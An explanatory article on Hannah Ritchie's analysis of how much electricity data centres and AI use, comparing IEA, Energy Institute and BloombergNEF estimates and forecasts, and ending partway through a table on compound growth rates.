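# Hannah Ritchie on uncertainty in forecasts of AI and data-centre electricity growth

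## Who Hannah Ritchie is, and what data-centre electricity figures count

Hannah Ritchie is a data scientist and Deputy Editor at Our World in Data, an online publication that collects and explains data on the world's largest problems. Since November 2024 she has written several articles about how much electricity artificial intelligence (AI) uses, how much it may use in the future, and how reliable these estimates are. Some people worry about how this demand will affect carbon emissions, others worry about local grids and power prices, and those who want AI to grow worry that there won't be enough electricity. Most of Ritchie's figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that gathers energy statistics and models future supply and demand.

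Ritchie has a PhD in GeoSciences from the University of Edinburgh. She joined Our World in Data in 2017 and became Deputy Editor and Science Outreach Lead in 2023, according to its profile page, *Hannah Ritchie*. She also writes a free newsletter in her spare time, which was called Sustainability by Numbers until the end of 2025. Ritchie then told its roughly 67,000 subscribers in *Some changes to Sustainability by Numbers in the new year* that it would become By the Numbers and cover more than environmental subjects. AI was the topic her readers requested most, but she avoided it for a long time. She explained in *What's the impact of artificial intelligence on energy demand?*, published in November 2024, that good data was hard to get and that without it she would be "just wand-waving". New IEA projections helped change her mind, as did press coverage that kept quoting amounts of energy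 that sounded enormous because they weren't compared with what the world uses for everything else.

### What the figures count

The electricity data centres use over a period is usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a billion kilowatt-hours. Developers describe the size of their buildings in megawatts (MW), which measure how fast a site uses energy at a given moment, so the two units are easy to mix up. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW, according to the IEA, and a large AI one can draw more than 100 MW. A 100 MW site running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 0.88 TWh.

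A data centre is a building of servers and supporting equipment that runs digital services such as email, film streaming, online banking and AI. An AI-focused data centre is for training AI models or running them once trained, which is called inference. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), AI computing relies on graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, while ordinary web servers use general-purpose chips. The IEA counts AI-focused data centres separately, but their electricity use only approximates that of AI, because some AI work presumably runs in ordinary data centres and some runs on phones and laptops.

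For 2025 the IEA puts all data centres at 485 TWh, roughly what Germany generates in a year, and the AI-focused ones at 155 TWh. These totals include the cooling and lighting as well as the servers. They leave out the device on which someone reads the answer, and they leave out cryptocurrency mining, which matters a good deal further on. In Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), Ritchie divides both by the electricity the world generated that year:

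- all data centres: 485 ÷ 31,800 = 1.5%
- AI-focused data centres: 155 ÷ 31,800 = 0.5%

Data centres that do not specialise in AI used the remaining 330 TWh, but the AI-focused share is rising quickly. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that electricity use in 2025 grew by 17% across all data centres and by 50% at AI-focused ones. Those rates imply that AI-focused sites accounted for roughly 50 of the 70 TWh that data centres added that year.

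The percentages depend on whether data-centre use is divided by the electricity the world generates or the electricity it consumes, though the difference matters little. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. This is less than generation because power stations use some of their own output and power lines lose some more. Data centres account for 1.7% of consumption.

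Electricity is only part of the energy the world uses, which also includes petrol burned in cars, gas in boilers and coal in steelworks. Ritchie puts the world's primary energy, meaning the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion, at 177,000 TWh in 2024, of which electricity was about 18%. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* (Evans and Nam, 2026) puts electricity's share of final energy, the energy that reaches users, a little higher, at around 22%. On either measure, data centres' 1.5% of electricity is about 0.3% of energy, and AI's 0.5% is about 0.1%. Ritchie writes in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, a 2026 newsletter article, that "the AI debate is an electricity one, not an energy one." Reporting the 1.5% as a share of "the world's energy" overstates data centres' share about fivefold.

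The smaller percentage, the share of primary energy, can also mislead, because it makes electrical demand look easier to meet than it is. Roughly two-thirds of primary energy is lost as waste heat, as Evans and Nam point out, but nearly all the electricity from a wind turbine or solar panel can be used directly. A terawatt-hour of electricity therefore does more useful work than a terawatt-hour of coal. For questions about power stations and grids, the share of electricity is the right measure.

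A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whereas a scenario is a projection of what would happen if stated assumptions held. The IEA publishes four scenarios for data centres. Its central scenario, the base case, assumes that current regulations continue and that manufacturers ship servers at the rate the industry expects. The other three vary how fast people adopt AI, how efficient the technology becomes and how much bottlenecks slow construction. Ritchie often quotes the base case, but she told her newsletter readers in 2026 that she was not offering the IEA's projections as "ground truth".

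### How researchers arrive at a total

The 485 TWh figure is an estimate, because most governments do not collect separate statistics on data centres and instead include their electricity use in the total for commercial buildings. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, reviewed more than 100 publications that try to estimate this use and sorted them by method.

The method with the most explanatory power works from the bottom up. It starts from the number of servers in use, which analysts infer from shipments and from how long a server lasts, and then multiplies:

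*electricity = servers × average power per server × hours × overhead*

The overhead is the whole building's electricity use divided by the computing equipment's use. In a hypothetical example, a million servers averaging one kilowatt each would use 8.76 TWh in a year, and an overhead of 1.3 would bring the total to 11.4 TWh. The IEA's total comes from a more detailed model of this kind.

In her first article, Ritchie described an early and much simpler version of this method by the researcher Alex de Vries. Nvidia had about 95% of the market for AI servers, so de Vries calculated how much electricity all the servers it delivered in 2023 would use at full capacity, and got 5 to 10 TWh. That is an upper limit for one year's deliveries from one company, and it leaves out every AI server already in place. The method needs shipment data and a power rating, which are not always easy to get. Much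 of the data is expensive or proprietary, as Kamiya and Coroamă note, and AI has made servers so varied that a measurement from one data centre is a less reliable guide to the next.

Another approach is to add up data centres' installed capacity in megawatts and multiply it by the share in use. A 100 MW site uses 0.44 TWh a year at 50% and 0.70 TWh at 80%. The share is hard to estimate because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and, according to the IEA, often start with a bigger grid connection than they need.

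Researchers can also add up the electricity use that companies report. Kamiya and Coroamă calculate that the four largest operators used about 35 TWh across their whole businesses in 2018 and more than 110 TWh in 2023, with data centres accounting for perhaps 80% of it. These totals are a useful check on the other methods, but they can't be used to work out how much of the electricity went to AI.

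The weakest method picks a proxy such as internet traffic and extrapolates its growth. All the estimates for 2023 that Kamiya and Coroamă graded "low" used this method, and they ranged from 480 to 2,000 TWh. Those graded "high" ranged from 210 to 440 TWh. After checking these against regional studies and data from 60 large operators, the two researchers settled on 300 to 380 TWh. They had tried to write objective criteria for the grades but gave up and used their own judgement. But an earlier review supports their assessment. In *How much energy do data centers use?*, Mytton reports that he and a co-author examined 258 estimates and found only two research groups with credible global models.

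Even the careful estimate for 2023 has a range of 80 TWh, which is more than the worldwide increase in data-centre electricity use in 2025.

### Two totals for the same year

In June 2026 the Energy Institute, a professional body, included data centres for the first time in its widely used annual review of world energy. It put their electricity use in 2025 at 788 TWh, while the IEA's figure was 485 TWh. Although the year had already ended, the two figures differ by 303 TWh, about twice what the IEA estimates all AI-focused data centres worldwide consumed.

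Ritchie looked into the gap between the Energy Institute's and the IEA's figures for Our World in Data. The largest identifiable cause is cryptocurrency mining, which the Energy Institute includes and the IEA does not. She puts mining at 150 to 200 TWh, which would explain between half and almost two-thirds of the gap. That range may be imprecise, since IEA 4E, a research programme on efficient equipment under the IEA's auspices, cites an estimate of around 110 TWh for mining in 2022.

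Ritchie tentatively attributes the remaining 100 to 150 TWh to differences in method. The Energy Institute takes its data from the analytics company S&P Global, which multiplies installed capacity by an assumed rate of use, while the IEA tries to model the consumption of the equipment and its cooling more directly. Neither organisation publishes enough detail for an outsider to determine whether method explains the difference.

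| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, without cryptocurrency | 270 TWh | 485 TWh | 80% |
| Energy Institute, with cryptocurrency | 411 TWh | 788 TWh | 92% |

The two series differ much more on how much electricity data centres use than on how fast that use is growing. This matters less to readers interested in the trend than to grid planners, who need to know how many power stations the growth will require. The sources also differ on individual countries. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, calculates from the Energy Institute's data that American data centres use 7% of the country's electricity generation. Ritchie's figure, based on IEA data, is 5%.

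The two totals measure different things, so both can be right. A projection and its baseline therefore have to come from the same source. Someone who compared the IEA's 2025 figure with a later one that included cryptocurrency would see growth that never happened.

### The missing energy

Much of the uncertainty exists because the companies publish little about how much electricity their servers use or what the servers are doing, although they know both. Ritchie asked for more openness in her first article and again in 2026. By then, Google had released a figure for a typical text query to its Gemini model, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given one for ChatGPT without saying how he got it. The IEA has also called for more systematic disclosure.

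A calculation that Ritchie took from the IEA's 2026 report and set out in her newsletter shows how much remains hidden. Suppose that people send chatbots 10 billion text queries a day and that each uses one watt-hour (Wh), a billionth of a gigawatt-hour (GWh):

- 10 billion × 1 Wh = 10 GWh a day
- 10 GWh × 365 = 3,650 GWh, or 3.65 TWh a year
- 3.65 ÷ 155 = about 2% of the electricity used by AI-focused data centres

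Both assumptions are high. Ten billion is about the number of Google searches and four times ChatGPT's reported volume, and published figures for a typical query are mostly around 0.3 Wh. With ChatGPT's reported volume and 0.3 Wh a query, the total falls below 0.3 TWh. Text chat, the use of AI that most people picture, accounts for about 2% of the electricity.

The reported amounts of electricity used for training are too small to explain the gap. Training Grok 4, a fairly large model from xAI, used around 0.31 TWh by an outside estimate. It would take nearly 500 training runs of that size in a year to fill the gap.

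Video is more promising. In the IEA's tests for its 2025 report, generating a six-second clip of modest quality used around 115 Wh in the graphics processor alone, compared with 0.3 to 5 Wh for a piece of text. By the IEA's rule of thumb, 100 TWh would produce about 950 million hours of video. Only the companies know how many hours people actually generate.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and call on other software, also use a lot of electricity. Ritchie assumes about 100 Wh for a demanding agent task, including cooling and the rest of the building. At that rate, agents would have to complete about four billion demanding tasks a day to account for the missing electricity, which is more than all the daily queries reported for ChatGPT. Agents can hardly be the main explanation for 2025, though their share may be growing.

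Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people don't explicitly ask for: the summaries above search results, the ranking of social media feeds, advertising, translation and content moderation. Businesses also use AI in other ways, from office software to drug discovery. This fits the arithmetic, since such systems run constantly and at high volume. But she reaches this explanation mostly by ruling out others, and no company has published the breakdown that would confirm it.

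The known uses come to 2% of the 155 TWh, but that isn't evidence that the total is too high. Ritchie points out that the IEA didn't build its estimate from queries. It multiplied the number of servers shipped by the power they draw, whatever the servers are used for. The total could still be wrong for other reasons, for instance if the model overestimates how heavily servers are used. The small share from known uses shows how little anyone outside the companies knows about where the electricity goes, and so about which uses would have to grow for the total to grow.

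## How far the forecasts differ

Forecasters have to project data-centre electricity use even though nobody outside the companies can fully account for today's total. The IEA has made five projections in under three years, and they have changed by hundreds of terawatt-hours.

| Published | Starting point | Coverage | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 460 TWh in 2022 | Data centres and cryptocurrency | Could double by 2026, to about 920 TWh |
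| October 2024 | 2023 | Data centres | 223 TWh more by 2030 |
| April 2025 | 415 TWh in 2024 | Data centres, no cryptocurrency | 945 TWh in 2030 |
| April 2026 | 485 TWh in 2025 | Data centres, no cryptocurrency | 945 TWh in 2030 |
| November 2026 | About 500 TWh, by implication | Data centres | About 1,000 TWh in 2030 |

The two 2024 projections are the figures Ritchie gave in her first article on AI. The next two come from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of its 2025 report, and *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The last is from the World Energy Outlook, the IEA's main annual publication, as reported by Euronews in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA often rounds 945 to 950, which is probably why *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, describes a marginal increase between the two April reports.

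### The 2024 projections

The IEA's projections from 2024 seem to have missed in opposite directions. In January it projected that data centres and cryptocurrency together could use 920 TWh of electricity in 2026, twice as much as in 2022. Adding Ritchie's 150 to 200 TWh for mining to the IEA's 485 TWh for data centres gives 635 to 685 TWh in 2025. To reach 920 TWh a year later, the total would have to grow by 34% to 45%, at least twice as fast as data centres' electricity use grew in 2025.

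By October the IEA expected data centres to add only 223 TWh between 2023 and 2030. Ritchie called this "a bit underwhelming" and took the message to be that "everyone just needs to chill out a bit". She pointed out that it was lower than the January projection and suggested that improving chip efficiency could explain why the IEA expected so little growth during an AI boom. But she also wrote that forecasting even five years ahead was starting to get "highly speculative", and that nothing guaranteed the IEA would be right.

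Six months later, the IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would grow by 530 TWh, from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. Comparing this with its earlier projection of 223 TWh understates the revision, because the earlier projection started in 2023. The IEA now estimates that data centres used 360 TWh in 2023, so its base case implies growth of 585 TWh from 2023 to 2030.

In October 2024, the IEA tried to allow for error by adding cases with faster and slower AI growth, which were reportedly 170 TWh apart. Even if that whole range had been above the central figure, the fastest case would have reached only 393 TWh, less than the IEA's later base case.

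The October projection also looks too low against actual growth. Data centres added 125 TWh between 2023 and 2025, more than half of the 223 TWh the IEA had expected over seven years. If they grow by 17% again in 2026, they will have added about 207 TWh in three years. The IEA more than doubled its projection in April 2025, though part of the increase may reflect better modelling, since the 2025 report was its first comprehensive study of the subject.

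### The four cases

The 2025 report introduced the four scenarios that the IEA still used in April 2026:

- **Base case.** The IEA follows the computing industry's projections of server shipments and allows for shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections.
- **Lift-off case.** People adopt AI faster. Manufacturers expand their output of chips and power equipment, and waits for grid connections get shorter, so companies can build more.
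- **High-efficiency case.** Demand for digital services is the same as in the base case, but developers use smaller models where these are good enough, models and hardware improve faster, and some of the work moves to phones and other devices.
- **Headwinds case.** People adopt AI more slowly and companies struggle to make money from it, which reduces investment. Local constraints delay construction, and high interest rates or trade restrictions could have a similar effect.

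The IEA treats its 2035 values as exploratory because so much could change by then. The 2025 base value below is calculated from the IEA's statement that the lift-off case was around 45% higher.

| Case | 2030, 2026 report | 2035, 2025 report | 2035, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 945 TWh | about 1,200 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| Lift-off | 1,008 TWh | over 1,700 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| High efficiency | 868 TWh | about 970 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
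| Headwinds | 833 TWh | about 700 TWh | 942 TWh |

In the high-efficiency case, total electricity use in 2035 is 180 TWh below the base case. All of the net saving comes from data centres that businesses run for themselves, which use 37 TWh instead of 234 TWh. The largest operators use slightly more than in the base case. The saving therefore seems to depend heavily on work moving from company server rooms to bigger, better-run data centres.

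The 2026 report did not change the base case but brought the other cases' 2030 figures closer to it. The IEA says data-centre demand tripled by 2030 in its original lift-off case, which means about 1,245 TWh, and the new figure is 1,008 TWh. The original headwinds case levelled off at around 700 TWh after 2030, so it must have been near that figure in 2030, and it is now 833 TWh. The gap between the highest and lowest cases in 2030 has shrunk from roughly 550 TWh to 175 TWh.

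*The IEA Weighs in* describes the cut to the near-term lift-off case as the only significant revision, and the IEA itself calls the two lower cases "largely unchanged". Both descriptions seem inconsistent with the headwinds case, whose value for 2035 rose by about a third. The IEA says the lower cases now separate from the base case later than before because investment is strong and AI uses that need more energy, such as agents, are spreading. So the pessimistic case for AI now has data centres using nearly twice as much electricity in 2035 as in 2025.

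### How much of 2030 is locked in

Discussing the 2026 report in her newsletter, Ritchie wrote that the high and low scenarios were within around 100 TWh of the base case in 2030 and that demand "basically doubles" in all of them. The 100 TWh figure is about right, since the scenarios range from 63 TWh above the base case to 112 TWh below it. But "basically doubles" overstates growth in the headwinds case, where demand rises by 72%.

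Her explanation is that much of the supply for 2030 is already "locked in". Data centres take several years to build, chips and other equipment are scarce, and new power supplies can't be built quickly. After 2030 these limits loosen, and the gap between the highest and lowest cases widens to 695 TWh by 2035.

The evidence for an upper limit on growth is good, at least for the next couple of years. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production can support at most about 25 gigawatts (GW) of AI servers a year through 2027. In the IEA's base case, around 20 GW are added per year by 2030. A new chip factory takes about two years to start operating. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and around five for a gas turbine, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten years.

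But these limits are firmer for 2027 than for 2030. The memory shortage could last until at least late 2027, which leaves time for production to catch up before the end of the decade. The IEA wrote in 2025 that a data centre can be operational in two to three years, so a company that decides to build one in 2027 could have it running in 2030 if it can get power.

The lower limit depends on money as well as construction. The IEA estimates that its projected growth requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. AI companies can't fund all of this themselves, and the lenders and shareholders they need became more cautious in late 2025. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025. Even after a company has started a building, it can choose to install fewer servers, and a data centre without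 servers uses little electricity.

There is also a problem with reading the distance between scenarios as a margin of error. It shows how the result changes when the IEA varies the assumptions it has chosen to vary, and it can't show an error that all four cases share. One shared assumption is how heavily data centres use their installed capacity. The IEA puts this at 48% for 2030 in every case. For the base case:

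- 226 GW × 8,760 hours × 48% = about 950 TWh
- 226 GW × 8,760 hours × 53% = about 1,050 TWh

An increase of five percentage points would add about 100 TWh, more than the difference between the base and lift-off cases. The IEA has grounds for its assumption, since its estimates for 2023 to 2025 are all 48% or 49%. But those estimates are modelled, and AI work could change the pattern.

The record since April 2025 partly supports Ritchie. The IEA kept its base case for 2030 in the first year and reported that growth in 2025 was in line with its projections. The World Energy Outlook of November 2026 then gave about 1,000 TWh, only 6% above the base case, though the figure is rounded and the true revision could be smaller or larger. The increase is within Ritchie's 100 TWh. The new figure is also almost exactly the same as the IEA's lift-off case from seven months earlier, but it comes from the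 Outlook's Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies governments have announced and was not presented as a case of unusually fast AI growth.

Locked-in demand is a reasonable explanation for why the cases are close together, but a weaker reason to trust them, since the October 2024 range was also narrow.

### What the growth rates imply

Going from 485 TWh in 2025 to 945 TWh in 2030 means growing by the same percentage five times:

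- (945 ÷ 485)^(1/5) − 1 = 14.3% a year

Data centres grew by 17% in 2025. If they kept that up:

- 485 × 1.17^5 = about 1,063 TWh in 2030

If last year's growth rate continued, demand would exceed even the lift-off case. The projected total is sensitive to rounding. The IEA's totals for 2024 and 2025 give a growth rate closer to 16.6%, which leads to about 1,045 TWh, still above the lift-off case's 1,008 TWh. All four cases assume that percentage growth slows.

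Construction can speed up even when percentage growth slows. Data centres' electricity use rose by about 70 TWh in 2025, and it would rise by an average of 92 TWh a year until 2030 in the base case and 105 TWh a year in the lift-off case. These absolute amounts are a better guide than percentages to what is physically possible, because manufacturers and grid operators have to supply a certain number of chips and connections.

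The slowdown is much sharper for AI-focused data centres. Their electricity use grew by 50% in 2025, but in the IEA's base case it grows by 25% a year after that, from 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030. If it kept growing by 50% a year, it would reach nearly 1,180 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA projects for all data centres in any of its cases. The IEA expects slower growth because the industry projects that annual shipments of AI chips will rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. If chipmakers ship more than that, the base case will be too low, even if the rest of the model is accurate.

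### Forecasts from outside the IEA

Ritchie wrote in her newsletter that other analysts' outlooks were "quite different" from the IEA's. In her July 2026 article for Our World in Data, she wrote that some people consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand, though she didn't name them. The research firm BloombergNEF has published some of the higher projections. Its *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), which summarises a report commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, projects that data centres will use 2,354 TWh in 2035. For the same year, the IEA projects about half of that in its base case and 1,637 TWh in its lift-off case.

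Part of the difference comes from where the forecasts start. BloombergNEF describes its figure as almost a quadrupling, so its current total must be a little over 590 TWh, at least 100 TWh more than the IEA's. That could reflect wider coverage, a different method or both. If the starting year is 2025, the growth can be compared directly:

- IEA base case: 2.5 times the 2025 total by 2035
- IEA lift-off case: 3.4 times
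- BloombergNEF: just under 4 times

Multiplying the IEA's 485 TWh by four gives 1,940 TWh. More than half of the gap between BloombergNEF's figure and the lift-off case therefore comes from BloombergNEF's higher starting total, and the rest from faster growth. Compared with the base case, however, BloombergNEF forecasts much faster growth.

The starting total can have an even bigger effect with other sources. Applying the IEA's base-case growth rate to the Energy Institute's 788 TWh for 2025 gives about 1,535 TWh in 2030. This is 590 TWh above the IEA's projection, even though the growth rate is the same.

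Forecasts given as a percentage of world electricity also depend on the assumed world total. BloombergNEF equates its 2,354 TWh with 7% of global demand, which implies a total of around 33,600 TWh in 2035. The IEA's 2025 report put a little over 1,700 TWh at 4.4%, which implies a total closer to 39,000 TWh. BloombergNEF's projection would be about 6% of the IEA's larger total.

BloombergNEF's projections have also risen quickly. In July 2026 it projected that American data-centre demand would reach 194 GW in 2035. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reports that this was 83% above the 106 GW it had projected in December 2025, which was 36% above its April 2025 projection. The forecast had therefore grown to about two and a half times its April 2025 level in 15 months. The gigawatts must describe capacity or peak demand. Average use of 194 GW would come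 to 1,700 TWh a year, and the country's total supply would have to double for that to be the 20% of American electricity that BloombergNEF projects.

The two organisations' forecasts are closer for 2030. BloombergNEF's main projection for the United States is about 118 GW (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*), while the IEA's base case has 100 GW of installed capacity there. If the two are measuring roughly the same thing, BloombergNEF's figure is 18% higher, a small difference compared with the one between their world totals for 2035. This fits Ritchie's view that forecasts diverge mostly after 2030.

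The forecasts differ mainly in how much weight they give to planned projects. BloombergNEF raised its American forecast mostly because the list of planned AI data centres had grown, according to 卜's Chinese-language news article *AI数据中心电力需求激增，美国2035年或消耗全国20%用电量*. The IEA acknowledges that investment and project lists point to higher demand, but it considers the lists an unreliable guide. Its example is Texas, where large electricity users, mostly data centres, had asked to connect 63 GW in December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026. Developers won't build all of those projects, and the highest demand the state's grid has ever met is 85 GW.

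That is a good argument against adding up announcements, but it doesn't settle whether the IEA's projection is too low. BloombergNEF also has a model based on chips, like the IEA's, and it projects 207 GW in the United States by 2033, more than BloombergNEF's main forecast for 2035. A projection based on chips can be modest or high, depending on how many chips the forecaster expects manufacturers to make and how many of them can get power.

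BloombergNEF's own analysis is a reason for caution about its higher power figures. The company expects demand from American data centres in 2035 to exceed what the grid and their own gas plants can supply by 19 GW, about a tenth of the 194 GW forecast. Unless someone closes that gap, data centres will never use that 19 GW.

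## Reasons for caution about high and low forecasts

In November 2024 Ritchie gave three reasons for doubting the most alarming forecasts of AI's electricity use. Similar predictions about computers had been wrong before, chips were becoming much more efficient, and manufacturers could make only a limited number of servers. She didn't think these reasons proved that demand would stay low. She distrusted low forecasts too, partly because the IEA had badly underestimated other new technologies.

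### The 1999 forecast

On 31 May 1999 the business magazine *Forbes* published "Dig more coal — the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They expected the internet economy to use half of the American grid's electricity in as little as ten years. Ritchie quoted their prediction that a billion PCs on the web would need as much electricity as the whole United States could then supply.

*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces Huber and Mills's article and the first replies to it. Huber and Mills estimated that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity demand. That is an average of 2,900 kWh per device. At that rate, a billion devices would use 2,900 TWh a year, about 80% of US consumption at the time.

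Huber and Mills estimated that the average user's PC consumed about 1,000 kWh a year, which was far too high. They assumed that a PC and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts, but four specialists from government and industry replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150. At 12 hours a week, the article's own figure for the average user, a 150-watt machine would use 94 kWh a year. The specialists also said the article had counted twice as many business PCs as there were. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then reviewed Mills's underlying report. Using measured data, they cut its estimate of internet-related electricity use by a factor of about eight, from 8% of American demand to 1%.

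By 2010, data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to a presentation by NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials. The comparison is inexact because Huber and Mills also counted PCs, network equipment and chip factories. But those would have had to use about 24 times as much as data centres for the total to reach half of the country's electricity.

Like Ritchie, the energy analyst Amory Lovins sees a parallel with AI. Lovins argued with Mills in 1999, and McKibben quotes him in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* as thinking the same thing is happening again. Lovins says investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants after the earlier scare.

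The parallel is imperfect because the 1999 forecast started from an estimate of electricity use at the time that was wrong by a factor of eight. Even a correct growth rate would have produced a wrong forecast. By contrast, the IEA's and the Energy Institute's totals for 2025 differ by a factor of 1.6, and cryptocurrency explains much of the difference. The episode is a good reason to check a forecast's starting figure, but it is weak evidence that fast growth won't happen.

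### Efficiency and Koomey's law

Ritchie acknowledged that Huber and Mills correctly predicted soaring demand for digital services, but electricity use did not soar as well. Her main evidence is a study of the years 2010 to 2018 by Eric Masanet and colleagues, which co-author Koomey (2020) summarises in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. The number of virtual machines in data centres rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level, while electricity use rose by only 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh.

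Ritchie connects this with Koomey's law, named after the same Jonathan Koomey. It describes the exponential rise in the number of computations a computer can perform per unit of electricity. Like Moore's law for the number of transistors on a chip, it is a pattern in past data, and nothing in physics guarantees that it will continue at the same speed.

Better hardware was only one source of data centres' electricity savings between 2010 and 2018. Operators also ran about five times as many virtual machines (simulated computers) on each physical server, so the number of servers rose by just 30%. They also cut the overhead for cooling and other equipment. Some of these savings are hard to repeat because a busy server has little idle capacity left to fill.

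Electricity use stays flat only if efficiency improves as fast as computing grows:

*growth in electricity = growth in computing ÷ growth in computing per unit of electricity*

| | Computing | Computing per unit of electricity | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, yearly average, 2010 to 2018 | 1.26 times | 1.25 times | 1.01 times |
| AI, 2025 | 3 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |

The second row combines two sources. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and the IEA reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Together they imply that computing per unit of electricity doubled. That probably overstates the improvement, because chips installed in December count fully towards the stock but used hardly any electricity that year. The IEA estimates that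 the efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 30% to 40% a year, which is still faster than the 25% that kept electricity use flat in the 2010s. AI hardware is still becoming more efficient quickly, but companies are adding computing power much faster.

The researchers who produced the 2010 to 2018 figures had anticipated this. They calculated that the available efficiency gains could hold electricity use roughly constant for one more doubling of computing demand. At 26% annual growth, demand doubles in three years, so those gains would have been used up by about 2021. Masanet also warned, in Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020), of "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade".

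Data centres' electricity use did rise, by about 12% a year in the five years to 2024, according to the IEA, and by 17% in 2025.

Efficiency can also lead people to use more of something by making it cheaper, which economists call the Jevons paradox. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Over the past year, though, the main providers reported that active users tripled and revenue grew fivefold, and many of the new uses need far more energy than a text query. Lovins cites an Nvidia manager's statement that running certain language models became 100,000 times more efficient in a decade. If so, a gain of that size didn't stop data-centre demand from growing.

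Ritchie's claim was more modest than the 2010 to 2018 figures might suggest. She wrote in 2024 that efficiency would not keep up with the demand for AI and that she had seen no estimate in which electricity use stayed level. She argued that electricity use might grow less than many people assumed, and that still seems right. Without any improvement in efficiency, tripling AI computing in 2025 would have tripled its electricity use.

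### Limits on supply

Ritchie illustrated supply limits with Alex de Vries's calculation that Google's electricity use would rise from 18 to 29 TWh a year if it answered every search with a language model. She thought a rapid switch very unlikely, not least because Nvidia probably couldn't make the servers quickly enough. She also pointed out that companies can build data centres faster than anyone can build the power stations and grids to supply them.

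Since then the shortages of memory, transformers and grid connections have made this argument stronger for the next few years. But a limit on how fast companies can add servers is different from a limit on how many they will eventually have. Take the estimate that memory production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year. With the IEA's assumption about how heavily data centres use their capacity:

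- 25 GW × 8,760 hours × 48% = about 105 TWh

Even with memory production stuck at that level, electricity use could rise by around 105 TWh every year, before adding cooling and subtracting retired servers. Over ten years, that would add about 1,000 TWh to today's total. The limit on memory production rules out explosive growth by 2027 but still allows very high demand in 2035.

Limits are also not fixed, because scarcity makes it profitable to get around them. Some American developers are building their own gas plants instead of waiting longer for a grid connection, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of such plants may power data centres by 2030. This is expensive, because a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses to be reliable, and gas turbines are in short supply.

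So far the limits have slowed growth without stopping it. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The IEA's base case has annual shipments of AI chips rising only 2.2-fold over the whole period from 2025 to 2030. The two measures differ because each newer chip does more calculations, but the base case still seems to need a sharp slowdown soon.

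Delays can permanently reduce electricity demand if investors lose patience before the data centres are finished. But that would be a failure of AI as a business, which we can't predict from a shortage of electrical transformers.

### Why low forecasts can be wrong too

Ritchie relied on the IEA for her low numbers in 2024, but she warned readers that it had been "very wrong" about solar power and electric cars. She had been harsher in an earlier newsletter article, *Electric cars are the new solar*, where she called it a golden rule to look at the IEA's projection for solar and assume the real figure would be much higher. She could forgive the first few misses because forecasting a new technology is hard, but she found it odd that the IEA kept making the same mistake after years of fierce criticism.

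Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, found that the IEA had raised its forecast for growth in renewable power by 76% in two years, partly because of a wave of new government policies. The IEA's base case for data centres also assumes that current regulations continue, but governments that want AI industries may change them.

LUT University in Finland reviewed the World Energy Outlooks that the IEA published from 1993 to 2022. According to pv magazine, the review found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it greatly underestimated wind and especially solar. Since data centres are a source of demand, one could argue that projections for them belong with the accurate ones.

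Forecasts of total energy demand were accurate because a world total adds up thousands of uses, and errors in one tend to cancel errors in another. AI is a single, fast-growing technology that depends on mass-produced equipment, which makes it more like solar panels than like total energy demand. However, the IEA has corrected itself faster than it did for solar, more than doubling its projected growth for data centres within six months.

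The IEA may also have underestimated how much electricity AI was already using. Its 2025 report attributed 15% of data centres' electricity use in 2024 to AI servers, but de Vries told Scientific American that he thought this was too low (*Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*). That share of the 415 TWh total is about 62 TWh, while the IEA's newer figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 103 TWh that year. The higher figure is consistent with his view, but it covers whole buildings and so may include more than the AI servers.

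For these reasons, Ritchie refused to call AI's electricity demand a "nothingburger". She expected it to be smaller than the headlines suggested but didn't claim to know that.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Ritchie regarded even a five-year projection as speculative and was very sceptical of anything beyond ten years. Compound growth shows why the extra years matter so much. Suppose one forecaster expects data centres to keep growing at 12% a year, the average for the five years to 2024, and another expects 17%, the rate in 2025:

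| Annual growth | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
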